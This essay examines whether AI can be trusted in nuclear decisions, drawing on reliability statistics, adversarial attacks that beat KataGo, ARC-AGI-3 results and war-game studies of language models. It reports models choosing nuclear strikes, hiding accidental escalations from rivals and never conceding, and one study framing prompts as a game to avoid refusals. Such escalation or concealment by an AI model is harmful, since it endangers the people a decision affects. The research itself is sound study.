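Engineers can train a machine on millions of simulated nuclear wars, even though it can't learn from real ones. Current AI models also start with some knowledge of almost everything people write about, and the best of them now solve problems unlike any they trained on. If simulation or general knowledge could replace experience, Wiener's objection would be much weaker. Simulation is easier to assess, because statisticians know how much they can infer from a good test record.

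### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a machine gets through n independent trials without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since an unreliable machine sometimes has a lucky run. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

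(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The rule explains much of the appeal of simulation. By that rule, as estimated earlier, an automated retaliation system would need about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch to show that its yearly risk was below one in 1,000. If the system had to judge one alarm a month, it would judge 36,000 alarms in that time. A simulator producing one alarm a second could supply that many in ten hours.

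Aircraft engineers were among the first to face the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an expected wait of 114 years. Fixing faults during testing did not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in the failure records of six programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to expose the last fault that had to be removed.

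Their calculation has an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. A flight computer takes in new data about ten times a second, so it has many more chances to fail than a system that acts once a month. If each test of the slower system took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that many slow systems could be tested so quickly, partly because testers also have to determine whether each answer was correct. But a machine that judges nuclear missile alarms might qualify, because it would act rarely and a computer can generate sensor readings quickly.

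Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how well a clean record predicts the future. For an observer who begins with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on a failure within the next 1,000. Someone who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe the system will achieve that before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence for such a belief, including good development methods, similar earlier products and mathematical proofs. They concluded that all of it together would raise confidence only modestly.

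A repair also weakens the record, because it may introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure it has not is to run the program for a long time again. This requirement is awkward for a system that learns, because retraining can change its behavior in situations unrelated to the fault its engineers wanted to fix. They cannot assume that the new version would pass the trials the old one passed.

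According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators used guidelines that instructed assessors never to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A reactor that needed to be safer than that had to have separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for a missile alarm is a second kind of sensor or a person with other information, provided that neither fails for the same reasons as the software.

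### From simulated cases to real ones

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after computers had become much faster and cheaper. They accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubt had become whether anyone could trust the simulator and the standard used to judge the answers. They also denied ever having proposed a single numerical limit for all software, which they thought would be absurd because systems differ so much.

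Part of the nuclear problem is easy to score in simulation. A machine that launches in response to a simulated false alarm has made a mistake. In a simulated real attack, whether it should have launched at once depends on the losses someone has assigned to each outcome, which a simulator cannot supply. Simulation is therefore a more convincing test of whether a machine recognizes an attack than of whether it chooses the right response.

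How far to trust the simulator is a harder question, but it can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, in which case the average loss is the failure rate. Any group of cases has a probability of coming up in reality and a probability of coming up in the simulator. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible groups. It is 0 if the simulator matches reality perfectly and 1 if the two have no cases in common.

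The cases that the machine gets wrong are one such group. If the same answers count as wrong in both settings, the real and simulated failure rates can therefore differ by as much as the total variation distance, but no more:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + total variation distance.

Suppose three million simulated trials without a failure have put the simulated failure rate below one in a million, but one real attack in 20 is of a kind that the simulator never produces. The distance between simulated and real attacks is then at least 5%. If the machine mishandles every attack of that kind, it will fail in about 5% of real attacks, which is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million bound. Running another three million simulations would improve the estimate of the simulated rate but would not reduce the 5%.

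This is a worst case, not a forecast. The machine might respond well to attacks its makers never imagined, but simulated trials cannot show whether it would.

An engineer could reply that a simulator doesn't have to match reality if it is broad enough. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in reality as in the simulator, the real failure rate is at most k times the simulated rate. For example, if k is 1,000, a simulated rate below one in a million guarantees a real rate below one in 1,000. I know of no better general argument for large simulations, since it can hold even when designers badly misjudge how likely each kind of attack is.

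But the designers still have to include every kind of attack in the simulator. If they leave one out, no value of k is large enough. Parnas's example of a decoy nobody has seen before is such an omission.

A large number of simulated runs can hide how few situations have been tested. Suppose a system goes through three million runs based on ten scripts for how a war might begin, with small changes in timing and weather. If the choice of script is what matters, there have been only ten independent trials. Even if the system passes all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes the designers drew the scripts at random from all the ways a war could start, which nobody knows how to do.

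Estimating the distance requires real cases to compare with simulated ones. Engineers can check how well a simulator reproduces peacetime false alarms, but they have no nuclear attacks to check it against, and a few would not be enough. By the rule of three, even if there had been 30 attacks and the simulator had included every kind, about one future attack in ten could still be of a kind it lacked. With no attacks on record, the evidence is compatible with any distance from 0 to 1.

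The gap between simulation and reality is probably small for tracking a missile, since engineers can compare simulated flights with recorded ones. It may be large for predicting an enemy's plans, which the enemy could change because it has learned what the simulator contains.

### Learning by self-play

Programs that learn by playing against themselves seem to escape this difficulty. They generate their own experience, so they need no records of human games, and they have become far better than people at Go and chess. A machine might seem able to master war in the same way.

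Self-play works in these games because the practice game has the same rules as the real one. War has no complete list of legal moves, and the sides may disagree about what they are fighting for. To use self-play for war, designers would have to specify what each side can do, what it knows and what counts as winning, a task Wiener thought people would get wrong in war games. A machine could then play billions of games and become superb at the designers' version of war, but that skill might not carry over to a real one.

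Even when the rules are exact, use can differ from practice because the opponent may be unfamiliar. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can matter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network, but could not see the network's internal settings. During games, it could only place stones or pass.

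The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround and capture the ring. Against KataGo without the added rule, the ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly the number of positions it examined), enough to play much better than any person.

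Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, and it beat KataGo only by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudged. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited this weakness. KataGo's millions of games against itself had not exposed it either, because an opponent with the same weakness would not steer the game toward those positions.

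For most of a typical losing game, KataGo also estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A warning system that made the same kind of error could be accurate on familiar cases and still wrongly report a 99% probability of attack, enough to cross even the high threshold for retaliation.

The attacker in this experiment practiced on a copy of its opponent, which would be harder in a war because a government would try to keep its command software secret. Without further practice, the same attacker won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Secrecy therefore offers some protection. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero. He won more than 90% of his games against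 a KataGo program run by someone else. An enemy that understood the general weakness might not need an exact copy of the software.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

One remedy is to add the missing experience to training. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

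*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three more thorough defenses. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions, which by then included many more examples. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. This tested whether the older type was at fault, because it might judge groups of stones by local patterns that fail on large rings.

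New attackers beat all of them.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any training on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same program | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after the first repair | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
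| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| The vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages do not form a trend because the attackers and the amount of search differ. The attacker behind the 91% result did not use a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason and used a rule against repeating positions to revive a group that had seemed dead.

Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack was easy, and that new attacks on the repaired programs usually took more effort than the original. They thought that training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using a different training method, might eventually produce a Go program without such weaknesses. The programs date from 2022 to 2024, so the results do not show that the problem is permanent.

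For nuclear decisions, the pattern of failure is more informative than the percentages. After each repair, the program could handle the attacks it had seen but not a variation that people would find no harder. Go players could find such variations by playing thousands more games, but a government would discover its machine's weakness during the attack.

### Puzzles without instructions

General knowledge might help in situations that no simulation included. A person can often figure out an unfamiliar game by trying a few moves, and a machine with that ability would not need its designers to foresee everything. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released a test of this ability in March 2026.

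*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test consisting of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is, then carry out a plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games with no prior knowledge of them.

Scores depend on how many actions a player takes on first meeting a game. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

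(h / a)².

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the "upper-median best" human action count. The Decoder describes it as the second-best result among ten first-time players, with the best left out in case it was a fluke. Either way, the AI has to match a good player rather than an average one.

When the benchmark appeared, the leading models scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly, but they also depended on the harness, the software that shows a game to the model and sends back its moves. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI reran the model with settings that kept its reasoning and summarized older material, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game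 shown in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as long as every customer could use them and nobody had designed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged that this makes models from different companies harder to compare. The table therefore lists the two kinds of result separately.

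| Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Setup with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3%, run by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the 62.7% score for its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that ARC Prize also recorded the 99.9% score, using what it calls a Provider Adapter. The lower score is better for comparing models, while the higher score better shows what Astra can do when its developer's tools manage its memory.

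Even the lower score is impressive. The general claim that people respond flexibly to new conditions and AI can't is no longer true, though Scharre could plausibly make it in early 2025.

It is less clear how far the new ability extends. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a game it knew, using a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Opus 5 did much better without such help, but Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's designer thought the results were consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. Astra, a newer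 model, might do better.

### How a crisis differs from a puzzle

The games resemble a nuclear crisis in that nobody tells the player the rules. A president would not know how the other government makes decisions or what it would treat as a provocation, and would have to form a theory from scattered evidence. A machine that forms and revises theories well could help.

A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns mostly by pressing a button, seeing what changes and trying something else. A wasted action lowers the score without ending the test, and what the player learns on one level helps with the next. In a missile crisis, no one could learn from the result of a launch in time to use it. A machine could still gather information through safer actions, such as waiting for the radars or calling the other leader. Raising the alert level to see how the enemy reacts would be riskier, because it could make the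 enemy more likely to attack.

The games also involve no deception. Their rules are hidden but fixed, and people have solved every game, so each has a solution. A crisis may have no good solution, and an enemy may send false signals because it expects a machine to draw the sensible conclusion from them. KataGo illustrates this danger, since it played Go extremely well until an opponent set out to mislead it.

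Models with the same average score can also differ in how often they fail completely. A model could score about 63% by solving every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63% of levels and failing the rest. The first model would be slightly inefficient, but the second would be unusable for a decision that allows one attempt, so anyone choosing a machine for a crisis would need to know its rate of complete failure.

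Even a perfect record would leave the question of how to extend it to war. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar case, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If a model solved 100 out of 100 unfamiliar games, the formula would give it about a 99% chance of solving the next. That estimate is valid if the next case comes from the same population as the first 100, but nobody has shown that a nuclear crisis belongs to the same population as a set of games. Success on many different kinds of task would make the comparison more reasonable, particularly if some involved opponents who lie, but people would still have to judge how similar the crisis was to those tasks. Language models' behavior in simulated crises is more direct evidence, although it still comes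 from simulations.

### When there is little time to think

ARC-AGI-3 does not test how well a model decides under time pressure. It counts only actions that change the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. ARC Prize reports that Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,000, which suggests a great deal of computation. But the cost does not show how long each decision took or how much worse the model would have done with less time.

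The Go experiments show more clearly that extra time to search helps, because the researchers could set exactly how much KataGo searched before each move. After the nine-round arms race, one attacker beat KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that a different attacker's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

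Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays better than people at 64 visits, so a tester who set its time limit by its results in ordinary games might have stopped there. In the unfamiliar positions, the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched eight times as much. A machine that decides well and quickly in familiar cases may therefore need much longer in unprecedented ones, and a test on familiar cases will not show how much longer.

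Extra time did not always solve the problem, either. Against the original KataGo, the ring attack won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Wang and colleagues note that ten million visits take over an hour on good consumer hardware. At that speed, the seven minutes in Blair's timeline would allow at most about 1.2 million visits. Faster computers would allow more, but KataGo lost partly because it misjudged positions, and searching more of them was an inefficient way to correct that.

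Language models reason differently from Go programs, so these numbers do not carry over to them. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed greatly when its harness kept its reasoning, which shows that a model's ability depends on how people run it. Testers could measure the effect of time directly, though still in a simulation. They could give a model unfamiliar problems, an opponent who tries to mislead it and a single irreversible choice, then compare its error rate when it has seven minutes with its error rate when it has an hour.

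## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Since at least 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulated crises. These games provide some direct evidence of how the models behave in a crisis, but the results may not carry over to a real one. They also depend heavily on the game's design. Across three studies in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared pacifist in some setups and very willing to wage nuclear war in others.

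### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act for invented nations in a war game. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* makes the same study sound worse, reporting that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons. Both descriptions can be true, because a model counts as willing if it recommends nuclear weapons in even one of many games.

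The simulation's format may have contributed to the results. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cites a 2021 finding that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario but depended little on the kind of opponent they faced. Comparison with experts is the most useful kind of evidence, but this game offered no nuclear options, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

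### A tournament between three models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

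On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The models chose from 30 actions described in words and did not see the number Payne gave each one.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
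| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear announcements, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Larger nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic strike, including against cities |
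| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory, and a wide enough lead in territory won the game. Payne also added accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the list, and only the side responsible learned that the escalation was unintended.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts included an invitation to tell the other side about them, but no model did, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. This is discouraging for the hope that two machines would clear up a misunderstanding faster than two governments.

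### What changed when games had a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. The median value of its highest action in each game was 175 in the open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in the deadline games, which is in the range of threats against cities. It crossed the 450 line, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 17% of open-ended games and in every deadline game.

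| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Games won, open-ended | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |

The other two models' average actions hardly changed, so this is a finding about one model and not about language models in general.

GPT-5.2 surprised its opponents by escalating late in the game. In one 20-turn game, it mostly held back until turn 19, then chose multiple nuclear strikes. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's past actions had been milder than its threats. In a 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11, and its reasoning raised the possibility that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude and Gemini both had a record of GPT-5.2's earlier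 behavior, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had a chance to recover, and it misled them once that chance was gone.

How much of the change the deadlines caused is hard to tell because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and rising powers. Of the four deadline scenarios, one threatened the player with the overthrow of its government and another with an imminent nuclear attack. The prompt for the nuclear attack scenario stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action," so a model that escalates may be following the prompt rather than reacting to the shortage of turns. An appendix mentions earlier rounds of the same scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests that the deadline caused the change, but Payne gives no figures for those rounds.

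Luck is a less likely explanation, even with so few games. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of four open-ended games and all eight deadline games. Only four of the 220 ways to choose nine games from twelve include all eight deadline games. If deadlines and scenarios made no difference and the games were independent, the probability of a split this lopsided would therefore be about 2%.

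A deadline in this tournament also differed from the seven minutes in Blair's timeline because it limited the number of turns. Models had no less time to think on the last turn than on the first, so the experiment does not show whether a model reasons worse in a hurry. But a losing player on the last turn had no further chance to recover. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." The experiment shows what a model may do when waiting can no longer help, which is relevant to a president who believes that the missiles will be lost if they stay in their silos.

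The first-strike scenario most resembles a missile warning because each player was warned that the enemy might launch within hours. In its game against Gemini, Claude wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It returned to its starting positions and eventually won. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4, although GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons by then. These are single games, and they mostly show that two models given similar warnings can have very different thresholds for acting on them.

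### Nuclear use in 95% of games

Most people who have heard of this study know it for the 95% figure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), for example, reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time." That is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because the study uses the same percentage for two things.

Payne first reports that both sides made nuclear signals, which can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, in 95% of games. He later reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first claim in its headline and quotes Payne making the second. Both figures can be right, since 20 of the 21 games could fit each description. Individual models crossed the 450 threshold for tactical nuclear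 use less often: Claude in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The figure for all games is higher because a game counts if either side crosses the threshold.

"Use" is also too strong a word for the category, which covers every action numbered 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so states may have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

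The 95% figure is the share of games, not decisions, that involved nuclear use. An appendix counts 28 times when a model chose 450 or above and the game continued. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%. The rate per game is still more worrying, because a single use in a real crisis could be a catastrophe. But the models usually chose something else, which also matters when judging them as advisers.

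Public accounts also misdescribe the de-escalation rate. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, and Payne (2026) describes the figure the same way in *Shall we play a game?*, his own essay on the results. In the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements and tests. After actions at 450 or above, opponents de-escalated in 18% of cases according to the main text and in 4 of 28 according to the appendix. Either figure makes nuclear threats look even less effective than the 25% does.

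All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised its choices of 950 in one game and 725 in the other to 1,000. GPT-5.2's record is therefore better than some summaries suggest, although a choice of 725 already meant several tactical nuclear strikes. A real war might also start this way, since once a leader goes to the second-highest step, even a small accident could lead to all-out war.

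### Why no model made a concession

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The closest they came was returning to their original positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Models that were losing either fought on at a lower level or escalated. Payne found this "somewhat alarming" and suggested that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

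The game's design may explain the escalation more simply. A model gained territory by escalating further than its rival, territory decided the winner, and the victory conditions included no penalty for deaths. The prompts also contained warnings against weakness, such as the statement in the alliance scenario that backing down would lead a model's partners to defect. This setup resembles the badly scored war game that Wiener feared.

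A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, similarly argues that the rules rewarded aggression and forced sudden jumps, and that the models still stopped short of attacking population centers in over 95% of games. (This percentage accounts for Gemini's deliberate choice to attack them but not the two accidents.) Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* adds that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

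The scoring can't explain the differences between the models, though, because all three played under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic attack and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear announcement, even though one side was slowly losing territory. So the models differ in their willingness to escalate, and Payne's results are better evidence of those differences than of how often any model would use nuclear weapons under other rules.

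### The same model in other tests

Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a very different test in August 2026. Experts wrote 76 scenarios about escalation, and eight models recommended one of five actions in each: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The test had no opponent and no score. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options.

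Here each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Jensen and colleagues also isolated the effect of pressure better than Payne could. They gave the models the same scenarios with and without sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. With these sentences, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It did not change significantly for five of the eight models. The added sentences set no deadline, so these results do not contradict Payne, but they suggest that a stated threat to the state's survival is not enough by itself to turn GPT-5.2 from dovish to hawkish.

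Less reassuringly, the models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question five times. All five answers matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and doctrines, but those differences don't justify inconsistent answers to an identical question.

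The test has no human answers to the same scenarios, so we don't know whether experts would be more restrained or more consistent than the models. The models also could not ask for more information or send the other side a private message, either of which may be the best thing to do early in a crisis.

A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), removed nearly every reason for restraint except a moral one. It asked nine models for a single decision on the last turn of a game. Only the models' side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation. The prompt never mentioned civilians and stated that the leadership expected to win. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

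GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English runs, including the 30 in which it was already certain to win. Its record across the three studies shows that a single test can establish little about a model's behavior.

| Study | Setting | GPT-5.2's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended games | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Reached 450 or above in all games |
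| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move, victory guaranteed by launching | Launched in 100% of English runs |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a government that had seen only one row would have badly misunderstood the model.

Touchent's design also helps answer the question that Payne's deadlines left open, because everything stayed fixed except which side was ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when it would otherwise lose and in none when the sides were level or it was winning. Every decision came on the last turn, so the prospect of certain defeat made the difference for that model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow this pattern, launching in 10% of runs when losing and 33% when level.

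The language of the prompt also mattered. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English, with Sonnet already winning, and changed only the language in which it had to reason. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Language has no bearing on whether a launch is wise, but it seems to have affected how much weight Sonnet, at least, gave to a mistaken or needless launch.

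None of the three studies includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on unfamiliar puzzles, so researchers would have to repeat the tests to see whether the findings apply to newer models. Greater ability might make a model's answers more consistent, but it would not settle how reluctant the model should be to use nuclear weapons.

### Whether a government would ask

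AI Frontiers argues that the situation in these studies will not arise. It says political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or blindly follow its advice. It also sees little military need for AI in these decisions, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none about using AI for nuclear decisions.

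This is a good argument against expecting a language model to be given launch authority, and Payne agrees, writing in his essay that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He thinks the results matter because models are starting to advise human strategists and will soon take part in lower-level combat decisions. Jensen and colleagues oppose letting models make nuclear decisions but expect models to influence the assessments and options that decision-makers see.

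The objection is weaker when a model only gives advice, partly because, as AI Frontiers itself points out, leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had time to drop the most dangerous early proposals. If a model drafts the first list of options for a decision that must be made in seven minutes, a president who rejects its advice on principle could still end up choosing from that list.

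Inconsistent answers would be more dangerous if several officers consulted the same model separately. In a hypothetical case where a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on some question, one officer who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that answer. If five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Whoever gets it may not know that the others got a different answer, and in a short crisis nobody may have time to compare.

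## How automated warning and weapon systems have met unforeseen situations

Automated warning systems have a record of real use going back to 1960, whereas war games can only suggest what a machine would do in a crisis. Several of these systems have met situations their designers did not foresee. On at least four occasions, sensors or computers wrongly indicated a nuclear attack, and people decided the warnings were false. In Iraq in 2003, soldiers acted on a computer's mistakes and shot down two allied aircraft. Official investigators examined most of the American cases, but accounts of the best-known Soviet case rely heavily on what one officer said years later.

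### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The US Air Force built its radar station at Thule, Greenland, to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. Its planners expected some false alarms, but nobody considered that the moon might cause them. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an Air Force history of the radar network, the planners asked in 1957 for a system that would reject alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

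On October 5, 1960, in its first week of operation, the radar station at Thule picked up echoes from the moon, and its equipment identified them as a possible missile threat. The radar had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is roughly 80 times farther away. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about three hundredths of a second at the edge of Thule's range and two and a half seconds for the moon. If a radar sends more pulses before an echo returns, it can match the echo to the wrong pulse and calculate a distance that is much too short.

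Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and Borning gives the same figure. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon in 1975 by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a less dramatic account. It reports that the equipment predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. It mentions no level of certainty, so the 99.9% figure is doubtful. It also suggests that the absence of impact points helped people reject the alarm, because a real attack should have produced them.

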